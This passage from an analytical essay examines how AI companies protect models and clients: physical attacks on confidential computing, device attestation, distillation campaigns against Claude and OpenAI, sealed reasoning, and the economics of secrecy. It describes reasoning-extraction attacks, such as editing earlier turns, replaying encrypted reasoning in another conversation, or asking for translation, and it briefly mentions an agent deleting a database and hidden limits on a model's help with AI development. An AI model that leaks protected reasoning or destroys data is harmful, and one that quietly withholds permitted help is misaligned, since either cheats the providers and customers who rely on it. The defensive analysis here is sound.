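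The weights are therefore only as safe as the processor's signing key, because anyone who obtains that key can sign a false report about an unprotected machine and receive *k* there. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025), based on a 2024 workshop, listed protection against physical tampering by well-funded attackers as an open problem, and within months researchers showed that physical attacks could succeed with little funding.

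### The physical attacks of 2025

Academic researchers disclosed three attacks on confidential computing in September and October 2025. Each requires physical access to the server because the attacker must place a small device, called an interposer, between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Processors | Equipment cost | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD | Under €50 | Data in protected memory |
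| WireTap | Intel | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Newer Intel and AMD | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine |

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. According to KU Leuven, the attack needs only limited access to the motherboard and leaves no trace. The university suggests that maintenance staff or a government surveillance programme could get such access. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built WireTap from second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Earlier work had put the cost of similar equipment at about $170,000.

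*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) has the most serious consequences for AI. The researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines and used them to sign false reports. They could then present an Nvidia chip's attestation from a different computer as their own, and run AI programs with no protection while passing the check. A developer who relied on that check would have sent the key for its model weights to an unprotected machine.

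The underlying weakness is that these processors encrypt memory deterministically. The same data in the same place always looks the same once encrypted, so someone watching the memory traffic can recognise repetitions. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel's earlier design for personal computers was stronger but could protect only 512 MB, while language models usually take up several gigabytes. The newer design protects up to 1 TB, which makes confidential computing practical for language models, but it is easier to attack.

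The manufacturers replied that their products were not designed to withstand these attacks. Intel (2025) called the first two out of scope, cited a 2021 paper in which it had stated the limits, and declined to add them to the public list of vulnerabilities. It said a feature of some newer processors gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel kept the same position after the third attack. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, AMD took the same view and planned no firmware updates. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

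Intel and AMD have a reasonable case when the server is in a well-guarded data centre. The Ritual engineer describes armed guards and biometric locks at Google's sites, where a stranger would have little chance of attaching an interposer. But the hospital in the example owns the building and can open its server whenever it likes, and the developer wants to hide the weights from the hospital. Confidential computing still makes copying the weights much harder for a remote intruder or an administrator who works only through software, as long as the software protections hold. Sometimes they fail. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) showed that the operator of a server with first-generation AMD confidential-computing chips could forge attestations without special equipment.

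Intel advises customers to find out who has physical control of the machines they trust, but an ordinary attestation doesn't include this information. The Ritual engineer points out that a report from an Intel machine in Google's cloud contains no Google signature showing that the machine is in Google's building. Intel has proposed a signed statement of ownership to fill this gap, but the tools for it weren't ready when he wrote.

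Knowing which machine sent a report also restores some of the benefit of separate keys. If the developer accepts reports from any genuine Intel processor, an attacker can unlock the weights with a key extracted from any one of them. The developer can instead accept reports only from 500 listed processors in buildings it trusts, so that the attacker has to reach one of those.

Apple took a similar approach in June 2026, when it rebuilt its assistant Siri on Google's AI (Stan, *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*, 2026) and began running some requests on Google's servers. Those servers use the Intel and Nvidia technologies that TEE.fail had defeated eight months earlier. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company doesn't rely on those technologies alone. Apple keeps a public-style ledger of every machine in the system, to which it can only add entries,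 and for the most sensitive components it requires attestations that trace back to at least two independent manufacturers. A stolen Intel key alone shouldn't get a false server past these checks. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

### Who fails the check

On phones, attestation makes a company dependent on Apple or Google. Apple's servers have to approve each new App Attest key. Google limits an app to 10,000 Play Integrity requests a day, and only developers who publish on Google Play can ask for more. An app with a million daily users would need 100 times that limit to check each of them once a day.

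Some honest users can't pass attestation, while a fraudster with a new, unmodified phone passes easily. A person who replaces the operating system on their Android phone, perhaps for better privacy, usually loses the device verdict. Play Integrity doesn't work on phones without Google's services. Google estimated that its 2025 changes reduced strong verdicts by about 14.5%, because that verdict now requires a security update from the past year. Many of the phones that lost it presumably belong to people whose manufacturer stopped sending updates.

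Companies can reduce this harm. When a check fails, Apple suggests limiting some features and watching the account more closely instead of blocking the user. On Android, developers can also read the hardware's attestation directly, without Play Integrity. BMI notes in its guidelines for the German wallet that this could support phones without Google's services, although the developer has to do more of the work.

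Desktop computers are the largest gap for AI companies, because coding agents run there. App Attest reached the Mac only with macOS 27 in 2026 and requires two security settings that are on by default but that some developers turn off. In the forum thread *DCAppAttestService.isSupported always returns false on macOS 27*, an Apple engineer explained that App Attest works only for full Mac apps, not for background services or other "non-app processes". That presumably excludes command-line tools such as Claude Code. A developer reported on Apple's *App Attest & DeviceCheck* forum that keys stopped working after a restart in macOS 27.2.1. On PCs, Play Integrity covers only games and apps that run through Google Play Games.

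An imitator can get around attestation that covers only some clients. If a company requires attestation from its iPhone app but also accepts unattested requests from a command-line tool on Linux, the imitator can pretend to be the Linux tool.

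## Model reasoning kept on the server by Anthropic and OpenAI

Attestation can show that a genuine app is running on a genuine phone, but it can't stop the phone's owner from saving a model's answers and training another model on them, a practice called distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI defend against distillation mainly on their servers, where they look for suspicious patterns across many accounts. They also withhold the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which is especially valuable to someone training a copy.

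### Sixteen million exchanges

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, operating a computer, understanding images |
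| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already given and write it out step by step. In others, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers so that it could use the grades to train its own model. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic released a new Claude model, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to that model.

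People disagree about how much these campaigns mattered. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* predicted that DeepSeek's campaign, probably the work of a small team, would have a negligible effect on its next model, but thought the other two companies had used Claude much more broadly. In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) called distillation the core of six companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They were describing the use of several American models over almost two years, so their conclusion doesn't contradict the doubt about DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude.

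### Patterns that no single account shows

The 24,000 accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each with Claude, which a busy programmer could easily reach. The prompts could also look like an honest customer's. Anthropic's example asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with "complete and transparent reasoning". The number of similar prompts from accounts that seemed to be working together revealed the campaigns.

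Software on a user's machine can't detect distillation spread across many accounts, because it handles only that user's requests. Distillers can also bypass the company's client by writing their own software. The server receives the requests from every account, along with their timing and payment details. DeepSeek's accounts, for instance, shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns.

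Distillers try to look like ordinary customers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

A company also cannot see what happens on its competitors' servers. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, the Chinese companies spread their requests over several providers so that nobody would see the whole operation, and their software switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one. Anthropic therefore shares signs of distillation with other AI companies and cloud providers. The agencies add that the distillers check the quality of what they collect to detect countermeasures, which may make defences such as Claude Code's decoy tools less effective.

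### Structured access

In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane made a more general case for keeping AI models on servers. Shevlane proposed that developers let people use a powerful model through controlled interactions instead of giving out copies, so that developers could restrict dangerous uses while still allowing safe ones. For this to work, users must not be able to remove the restrictions by modifying or reverse engineering the system, so Shevlane favoured cloud services over software that runs on users' hardware.

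Users can remove protections that run on their own computers. For example, anyone who downloaded the image generator Stable Diffusion could delete its safety filter. If a model runs on a company's server, users can't delete its filter, and the company can improve the filter the same day someone finds a way around it.

This arrangement is vulnerable to distillation, in which a competitor uses the model's answers to train a similar model without the restrictions. Anthropic says distillation is a safety risk because a copy may be able to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons but lack the original's safeguards. The company also has an obvious commercial reason to oppose distillation.

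### Why the reasoning is worth stealing

Suppose a customer asks Claude why a program crashes. Claude might consider three possible causes, check each against the code and rule out two before giving a one-line answer. A student model trained only on the answer learns the cause of one crash, but if it is also trained on the reasoning, it can learn how to find such causes.

*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that Anthropic measured a score of 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, for a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 71.8% for training on summaries of the reasoning. The full text gave a clear advantage, but the summaries were still useful. How useful depends on the student's score before this training.

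### Sealed reasoning

Anthropic can't delete Claude's reasoning after each answer, because Claude may need it for the next step of a task. In Anthropic's API, the customer's program sends the whole conversation back with every request, so it must include the reasoning. Anthropic therefore gives the program an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the program returns unchanged. Claude Code's signed summaries, found in the March leak, used a similar approach.

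If *r* is the reasoning and *k* is a key that stays on Anthropic's servers, the customer receives

*c* = Enc(*k*, *r*)

When *c* comes back, the server computes *r* = Dec(*k*, *c*) and gives the reasoning to Claude. The encrypted models in phone apps used the same formulas but were much easier to steal, because the phone had to decrypt the weights to run the model. With Claude, the customer's machine only stores *c* and never needs the key, so someone who takes the client apart can find *c* but not *k*.

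The weak point is Claude, which can read the reasoning once the server has decrypted it and also follows the customer's instructions. Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* explains that a user could get Claude to print the encrypted reasoning by editing the conversation that came before it, without attacking the encryption.

### What the server checks when the reasoning returns

Anthropic responded by tying each piece of sealed reasoning to the conversation that produced it. A simple way to do this is to take everything before the reasoning *r*, call it *x*, and seal its hash *H*(*x*) together with *r*. When the customer sends back the conversation as *x*′, the server computes *H*(*x*′) and compares it with *H*(*x*). If the customer has changed a single word, the hashes differ.

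Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* documentation for programmers describes two further checks, on which model is reading the reasoning and which account sent it.

| What the server checks | What it makes harder | What happens on a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier messages, tools and system prompt are unchanged | Editing a conversation so that Claude repeats its reasoning | An error, or Claude answers without the reasoning if the developer has chosen that |
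| The model may read this reasoning | Passing it to a model with weaker safeguards | Claude answers without it |
| The account created the reasoning or is linked to the one that did | Moving saved conversations to a new account after a ban | Claude answers without it |

The last check also protects ordinary customers if a conversation leaks. Sealed reasoning may contain private information that its owner can't see, and the check prevents a stranger from using another account to read it.

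Anthropic introduced the first check gradually. On Claude Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, it covers only API accounts created since August 31, 2026, because most of the abuse came from new accounts. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it covers every API account. Distillers with older accounts could therefore avoid the check for a while by using the earlier models.

All three checks work even if they are public. A distiller who has read the documentation knows which changes the server will reject but can't make it accept them.

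### The work for honest developers

Many developers edit earlier parts of a conversation for good reasons, but the server treats their edits the same way as edits by someone trying to distill the model. An agent that has worked for hours may replace its oldest messages with a summary to save space. Anthropic says this is probably the most common reason customers have to change their software. Other developers add reminders to earlier messages or change the list of tools partway through.

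Anthropic now offers its own ways to summarise old messages and change tools during a conversation. A developer can also set the server to drop any reasoning that fails the check, but Claude may then have to redo that reasoning, and the customer pays for the extra text. Anthropic recommends dropping reasoning only as a temporary fix.

Deleting private data has become more awkward. If a customer's password appears in the tenth message, a developer who deletes it also has to delete all of Claude's later reasoning, which may repeat the password.

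These restrictions can lower costs and shorten waiting times, because a conversation that only grows at the end works well with a prompt cache. Claude Code's request token originally had the opposite effect for customers behind a gateway. People who use Claude Code, Claude Cowork or the Claude website don't have to change anything, because Anthropic updated those products.

### The other measures of October 2026

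In its October announcement, Anthropic combined these checks with a classifier, a model that sorts requests into categories. The classifier works in two stages to detect attempts to extract reasoning. According to 许, it has blocked new kinds of attack, such as asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. Anthropic says the classifier wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of legitimate requests.

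Even a false-positive rate this low can affect many people. Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests is an attempt to extract reasoning, and the classifier catches all of these and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would block 1,000 attempts and 999 legitimate requests, so about half of the blocked requests would be legitimate. Anthropic's actual proportion may be much lower, but it depends on how common the attempts are as well as on the false-positive rate.

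The proportion has mattered more since September 24, when Anthropic began charging for requests blocked by safeguards with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Anthropic also sets stricter usage limits for accounts that keep sending such requests. The charges and limits together make it expensive to send thousands of variations until one works. Honest customers also pay when the classifier wrongly blocks their requests, though usually for only a few.

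Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts by October, some less than two hours after they began an attack. It said it had given up "meaningful revenue" by turning away paid requests totalling trillions of tokens. Any AI company faces this conflict of interest, since a distiller is also a large customer. Anthropic urged other companies to adopt similar defences, because distillers can otherwise move to whichever good model is least protected.

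Anthropic estimated from what it called "early evidence" that harvested data fell by 90 to 99%. Reuters quotes the same result as 10 to 100 times fewer tokens of extracted reasoning. At that rate, a distiller would need 10 to 100 times as many accounts to collect the same amount in the same time. The estimate is plausible, given how many routes Anthropic closed at once, but Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. If a distiller had found a method that was harder to detect, the real drop would be smaller than the estimate.

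### How OpenAI's models repeated their own reasoning

OpenAI had the same weakness. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which the company published on September 30, 2026, describes attackers who obtained its models' hidden reasoning by copying encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asking the model there to write it out in plain text. OpenAI says the attackers "did not break our encryption" or enter any database.

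Nobody could decrypt the reasoning without the key, but OpenAI's server would decrypt it in a conversation it didn't come from, and the model would then repeat it. Tying the reasoning to its original conversation prevents this, and OpenAI has since fixed the bug.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI first saw a little of this activity on July 1. On July 24 and 25, OpenAI recorded 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each, which is too few for any sensible limit on individual accounts to have stopped. By July 28 there were 15,000 suspicious users, and OpenAI says it shut the operation down that day.

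This pattern could be detected on the server, but detection took almost four weeks, and the attackers may have collected a lot in that time. Outside researchers reported a similar flaw to OpenAI in August. It may have been the same bug, found before OpenAI fixed it, or a closely related one. OpenAI said other companies' models had the flaw too and shared what it knew through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

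OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot AI but published no technical evidence, telling CyberScoop it was withholding details "for security reasons". This may be sensible, since the evidence could show distillers how OpenAI recognises them, but it means outsiders cannot check the accusation. Anthropic had at least described the kinds of evidence behind its own claims about Moonshot in February, such as request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff.

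### From 54.0% to 0.2%

Seven weeks later, on November 20, OpenAI described its broader defences in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. These defences combine model training, safeguards on individual requests, detection of coordinated campaigns and enforcement against accounts.

*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes two of the safeguards. When a user edits an earlier message, OpenAI's API drops the reasoning that came after it, whereas Anthropic's returns an error unless the developer has asked for the reasoning to be dropped. An attacker could also try to make a model put its reasoning in a tool call, for example in the query for a search tool. OpenAI now uses classifiers to look for such leaks before the customer's program receives the call.

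OpenAI tested its models with its own collection of attacks, which on average extracted protected reasoning from GPT-6 Astra 54.0% of the time and from GPT-6.2 Astra 0.2% of the time. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) notes that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. That was after the July campaign, so banning the accounts had evidently not solved the general problem.

A success rate of 0.2% hinders distillers because they need a large collection of reasoning. To get 100,000 pieces, they would need about 185,000 attempts at the old rate and 50 million at the new one. That many attempts would be expensive and would give the server far more chances to detect the campaign. The new rate would still be poor protection for a single secret. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would probably succeed within about 350 attempts.

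This calculation holds only if real attackers do no better than OpenAI's testers. The July campaign used a method that OpenAI called novel, so a test of known attacks gives little evidence of how the new version would handle another new method. The result is still strong evidence that the new version resists the attacks OpenAI knew about.

### What the visible answers still give away

Hiding a model's reasoning does not protect its answers or the summaries of its reasoning that customers usually receive with them, and a distiller can learn from both. DeepSeek's use of Claude as a grader did not require the hidden reasoning. Anthropic also says that some distillers use Claude to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at tasks.

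Javaheri and colleagues think reinforcement learning weakens the case for hiding the reasoning. They object that researchers usually test a defence immediately after distillation, even though a copier can keep training the model afterwards. In their experiments, simple attacks using data that anyone could get from current APIs improved a student model's reasoning as much as attacks that extracted the full hidden text.

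OpenAI's own experiment seems to show the opposite. The company trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, and according to O'Shei, after light reinforcement learning, those given the exact reasoning still did better than those given summaries. The two results may be compatible, since the kinds of task differed and longer reinforcement learning might have closed the gap in OpenAI's test. If so, hiding the reasoning makes copying a model slower and more expensive in computing but doesn't prevent a good copy. The added time and expense still help a company whose models are replaced within months.

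Javaheri and colleagues suggest that defences which consider many requests together could be more effective. This supports the other half of Anthropic's and OpenAI's approach, which is to search for patterns across accounts. In principle, this can catch a distiller who collects only ordinary answers. But it gets harder as distillers need less data, because a smaller campaign looks more like normal use.

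### Safeguards that customers can't inspect

O’Shei argues that customers pay for the hidden reasoning and need it to supervise agents, since it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. For example, an agent might write that it plans to delete a database, then do so an hour later. A summary might omit the plan, and the customer couldn't check the summary against the original. O’Shei concedes that a model's written reasoning isn't completely reliable, but argues that an unreliable warning is better than discovering the problem only after the damage is done.

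This objection is strongest for businesses that run agents with little human supervision. AI companies could let some verified customers read the full reasoning. However, DeepSeek and others used resellers because they couldn't get access honestly, and some of them would presumably try to pass the verification too.

A company can also change a model's answers on the server without telling anyone. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, whose limits on help with AI development were hidden until the company apologised in June 2026 and promised to make them visible. A researcher who got a weak answer could not have told whether the limits caused it or the model could do no better.

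Two developers found the hidden date marker in Claude Code by reading the program on their own computers. Nobody outside Anthropic can read the code on its servers. Customers can compare answers over time to look for a drop in quality, but models vary from one answer to the next and companies update them often, so a small deliberate change would be hard to prove.

Anthropic's newer checks on sealed reasoning are much more open. Anthropic documents what they compare, an edited conversation produces an error by default, and the server's response lists any reasoning it left out. An honest developer can therefore find out what went wrong and fix it. Giving distillers the same information does little to weaken the checks, because they don't rely on secrecy.

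The classifiers are harder to open to inspection. Apple lets outsiders examine the software on its Private Cloud Compute servers, but if Anthropic published its distillation classifier, distillers could test prompts against a private copy until they found some that passed, as people did with NeuralHash. Anthropic could instead show the classifier to an independent auditor and tell customers whenever it blocks or weakens an answer. Customers would have to trust the auditor, but they would know when the classifier had caused a poor answer.

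## What a leak takes from a defence and what it leaves

The leak of Claude Code's source in March 2026 damaged some of its defences much more than others. The decoy tools probably lost most of their value, while the sandbox that protects users from the agent worked as well as before.

Two older accounts help explain the difference. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, asked whether publishing a system's design helps attackers more than defenders. Peter Swire, an American law professor, asked when keeping a design secret works.

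### Anderson's equivalence argument

Anderson first made the argument in 2002, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, and developed it in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. It starts from how people find bugs. Testers find the obvious ones early, so each further bug takes longer. After *t* hours of testing and fixing, a large program fails at a rate of roughly

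*E* ≈ *K* / *t*

where *K* depends on how good the code was to begin with. If *K* is 1, a program with 10,000 hours of testing behind it fails about once in 10,000 hours. Security flaws are a kind of bug, so an attacker would also need about 10,000 hours to find one.

Now suppose the company keeps the source code private, which makes bugs five times harder to find. This slows attackers down. But if the testers also had to work without the source, their 10,000 hours achieved only as much as 2,000 hours with it. An attacker who had the source would find a flaw in about 2,000 hours, and one without it needs five times as long, which is 10,000 hours again. Writing λ for the difficulty factor, here 5, the two effects cancel:

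(1/λ) × *K* / (*t*/λ) = *K* / *t*

Anderson's result that open and closed systems are equally secure holds only for a program with many independent bugs, which people find at random and the company fixes immediately. Anderson doesn't conclude that real open and closed systems are equally secure. The result is useful for identifying how a real case differs from this ideal.

A leak creates one of those differences. In the example, attackers get the source of a program that had been tested without it, and they need 2,000 hours instead of 10,000 until the defenders catch up. The effect is smaller if the company's own programmers tested with the source, as Anthropic's presumably did. Anderson expects their testing to matter little for a large commercial product, because tens of thousands of outside testers soon contribute far more than a few dozen insiders.

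Attackers also have an advantage that doesn't depend on openness, because they need only one flaw. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker finds some bug after about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours finds about 1,000 bugs, so the chance that these include the one the attacker found is 1 in 1,000.

This account fits Claude Code's deny rules well, since their flaw was an ordinary bug that someone found and Anthropic fixed. It fits the request token badly, because the token's weakness comes from its design and testing will not remove it.

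### Swire's hidden pit

Swire began with two slogans that contradict each other. Programmers say there is "no security through obscurity", while soldiers in the Second World War learned that "loose lips sink ships". Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises Swire's 2004 answer, which is to ask separately how much any disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

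| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military secrets | Information sharing |

AI companies have information that fits each box. A harmless system prompt belongs with the public domain, and a coding agent's sandbox belongs with open source. The exact workings of a distillation classifier are closer to a military secret. OpenAI used an industry group to tell other companies how attackers had extracted its models' reasoning, because the information would have helped both attackers and defenders.

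How much secrecy helps a defence can depend on how often people can attack it. Swire's earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. A trespasser who doesn't know about the pit may well fall in, but one who has seen it will walk around it and can tell everybody else where it is. Swire concluded that hiding a defence works best on an attacker's first attempt, when an attack teaches the attacker little, and when attackers can't share what they learn.

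Packaged software fails on all three counts. Swire imagines a program with twelve possible ways in, eleven of which freeze it permanently. Someone with a single copy who picks at random has an 11 in 12 chance of freezing it. Someone who can make more copies will find the way in after 6.5 tries on average and 12 at most. Twelve people who each try a different one will find it at once, and can then post the answer online for anyone to read.

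In the mailing-list post *Re: Security & Obscurity*, Aitel (2004) argued that even this gave the defender too much credit. A researcher who has the program controls it entirely and can always return it to an earlier state, so one copy is enough. Swire had answered an earlier version of this objection by saying that attackers can't always do this, for instance when the software runs on someone else's system. Both are right, because Aitel is describing a client and Swire's exception is a server.

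Hidden surveillance is another exception, because it can monitor any number of people without revealing itself. If a distillation classifier returns an error, the distiller learns something from each refusal. A classifier that silently flags accounts for later review avoids this. Claude Code's date marker also never reacted visibly, but Anthropic had installed it on users' own computers, and after three months two people found it by looking.

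A company rarely knows how much attackers have learned. When Shostack discussed the paper, Swire agreed that this is often hard to estimate and named surveillance as the one clear case for secrecy.

### A hundred would-be copiers

A simple model shows how much a secret can deter attackers. Suppose 100 people want to get past a defence, and their potential yearly gains are spread evenly from $0 to $100,000. Each has to spend $30,000 to discover how the defence works and $5,000 to get around it. They give up if the total cost is higher than the gain.

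The total is $35,000, so the defence deters the 35 people who would gain less than that. If *d* is the cost of discovery and *w* the cost of the workaround, the number deterred is

100 × (*d* + *w*) / 100,000

Once the design leaks, discovery costs nothing, so the total cost falls to $5,000 and the defence deters only five people instead of 35.

How much a leak weakens a defence therefore depends on how the total cost was divided between discovery and the workaround. If discovery had cost $5,000 and the workaround $30,000, the defence would have deterred the same 35 people before the leak and 30 afterwards. Sealed reasoning is an extreme example, because Anthropic has already published what its server checks. Discovery takes a few minutes of reading, and nearly all the difficulty is in getting past the checks.

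The figure of 35 also holds only if everyone works alone. The other 65 people can all afford to investigate, and if one of them publishes the answer, the effect is the same as a leak. People could also share the $30,000. If about 95 do, each pays roughly $316 plus $5,000 for the workaround, and again only about five are deterred. Secrecy protects for longer against competitors who keep their discoveries to themselves than against hobbyists who post them.

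### How far AI has cut the cost of reading code

The $30,000 represents weeks of skilled work, and AI agents can now do some of that work for a few dollars. *CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, 2026) gave agents compiled programs built as reverse-engineering exercises, with five minutes and three attempts for each. Most programs accept only a certain password or file. Others compute a serial number from a username, and the agent has to write a script that gives the right serial for names it hasn't seen. Reproducing Claude Code's request token is a similar problem in a much larger program.

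| Model | Solved, of 12 new programs | Solved, of 8 public puzzles | Average cost per new program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | 3 | $0.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 2 | $0.54 |
| Kimi K2 | 5 | 1 | $0.14 |

GPT-5.5 took an average of 109 seconds on the new programs. It failed only on a serial-number program written in Rust, which adds a lot of extra material to compiled programs. But the new programs had only 17 to 54 lines of source code each, and all three models did much worse on the public puzzles, which were less tidy. Including its failures, GPT-5.5 cost about $4.24 for each public puzzle it solved.

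*Reveree* covers a larger sample of nine models and 88 puzzles from security competitions. With ordinary instructions, the models solved between 45% and 62% of the puzzles, at $0.86 to $2.87 per solution, and 70% of the solutions came within two minutes. Some of this success came from memory, as the models could reproduce answers to the easier puzzles from the description, without the program. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 48% of a harder set that showed little sign of memorisation.

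The failures in *Reveree* are more encouraging for defenders. On hard puzzles, agents usually mapped out the program but failed to understand what it did. Giving them more money, more time or an instruction to keep trying rescued only 10 to 15% of the failed runs each targeted. Claude Opus improved by about 11 percentage points between versions 4.5 and 4.7, but GPT-5.4 did about 6 points worse than GPT-5. OpenAI and Anthropic have released several stronger models since, so these rates are probably a low estimate for the end of 2026.

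Obfuscated source code seems to be easier. Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, asked models to translate short programs into Python and ran the translations to check them. GPT-4.1 succeeded with 93% of the original programs and 90% of the obfuscated ones. Asking a model to clean up the code before translating it usually made the result worse. The obfuscation was mild, with changes such as meaningless names and branches that never run, and the programs came from a well-known set of exercises that the models may have seen before. Still, renaming variables hardly affected GPT-4.1, which is an old model.

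Models still have difficulty with longer programs and stronger transformations. *JsDeObsBench* (2025) found that general-purpose models restored obfuscated JavaScript less reliably as programs got longer. *REBENCH* (2026) used 96 software projects and found that models had difficulty recovering the names and data types that compiling removes. In *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026), Qwen2.5-Coder cleaned up decompiled programs that contained fake branches, but this raised their preservation of the original meaning only from 71% to 73%.

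An agent therefore can't yet reliably take apart a large, heavily protected program for a dollar. But a person who wants to know how one check works needs to find only the relevant part, give it to an agent and test the answer. For a job of that size, $30,000 is no longer a realistic price. In Anderson's terms, AI reduces λ, because having the original source matters less when a machine can read the shipped version.

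### Rotation when rediscovery is cheap

Swire proposed filling in a pit trap once its location was known and digging another elsewhere. A trespasser who knows where all of last week's pits were must then attack as if for the first time. Rotating defences in this way can restore much of the deterrence that a leak removes.

Suppose the company in the model replaces its defence at regular intervals, and copiers have to discover and get around each version separately. With two versions a year, a copier who would gain $60,000 a year gains $30,000 from each version, which is less than the $35,000 it costs to discover and get around it. With *m* versions a year, the defence deters every copier whose yearly gain is below *m*(*d* + *w*).

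| Versions a year | Deterred when discovery costs $30,000 | Deterred while the current version is public | Deterred when discovery costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 70 | 10 | 12 |
| 12 | 100 | 60 | 72 |

When discovery is expensive, three versions a year are enough to deter everyone. If AI cuts the cost of discovery to $1,000, annual replacement deters six people, barely better than publishing the design. Monthly replacement still deters 72, but mostly because the model assumes copiers must spend $5,000 on a new workaround every month. If AI also cuts the cost of each workaround to $500, monthly replacement deters only 18.

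Software on users' machines has a further problem because customers don't all update at once. If the company releases a new version every month but its server has to accept each one for three months, a copier needs only four versions a year. If discovery costs $1,000 and the workaround costs $5,000, the number of copiers deterred then falls from 72 to 24.

Each release also gives copiers a hint. Anderson notes that experienced testers concentrate on recently added code. Someone who understood last month's version can compare it with this month's and study only what changed, so working it out again usually takes less work than it did the first time.

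A company can change a rule on its own server without any of these difficulties. It doesn't have to distribute the new version, so nobody can compare it with the old one, and the old one stops working immediately.

Some secrets are also much easier to replace than others. Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a reply to Swire, argues that this is a good reason to rely on a secret key rather than a secret method, which is Kerckhoffs's principle. A company can use different keys in different places and change them often, but it can't keep inventing new methods. It can also calculate how long a random key would take to guess. Nobody can calculate that for a method, so in a real case the company would have to guess the $30,000 figure.

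### The cases compared

| Defence | What ships to users | Adversary | What survives disclosure | How fast the company can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's request token | The function that computes it | Makers of imitation clients | The work of keeping up with changes, and legal risk | A new release, plus time for customers to update |
| Decoy tools | The code that requests them | Companies copying Claude | Little, unless the server chooses who gets decoys | The decoys at once, the request code with a release |
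| Date marker | The lists and the code that writes it | Resellers | Almost nothing | Only by hiding a different signal |
| API key in an app | The key | Anyone who wants free use | Nothing | At once, but the app stops working until customers update |
| Encrypted model on a phone | The weights and a way to decrypt them | Competitors and fraudsters | A watermark and legal claims | With an app update, but stolen copies keep working |
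| Stable Diffusion's filter | The whole filter | Users who want blocked images | Its use to people who keep it on | With a new release, but old copies remain |
| Permission checks in coding agents | The checks and the sandbox | Attackers who mislead the agent | Nearly everything, apart from unfixed bugs | A new release, sometimes within a day |
| App Attest | An interface to a key in the phone's chip | Makers of modified apps | Everything, while the chip keeps its key | One phone's key at once, a flawed chip only with new hardware |
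| Sealed reasoning | Encrypted text without the key | Companies copying the model | Everything, while the server keeps its key | At once |
| Distillation classifiers | Nothing | Companies copying the model | Part, since copiers could practise against them | At once |

The date marker did worst in this comparison. In the deterrence model, working around it would take almost no effort after disclosure, so it would then deter almost nobody.

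An embedded API key is just as weak, and its loss can cost the company far more.

Distillation classifiers are the hardest of these defences to categorise. They run on the server, where the company can change them in an afternoon, but they depend on secrecy more than sealed reasoning does. If a classifier leaked, it would be as exposed as Apple's NeuralHash. The company would have to retrain it and couldn't be sure that the new version would fail on different inputs.

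### Secrecy as one layer among several

Supporters of secrecy don't have to claim that it will last. They can argue that a company should use every layer that costs attackers more than it costs the company. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, gives a formula for how quickly layers add up. If each of *n* layers fails independently with probability *p*, and *N* attackers each try once, the chance that at least one gets through them all is

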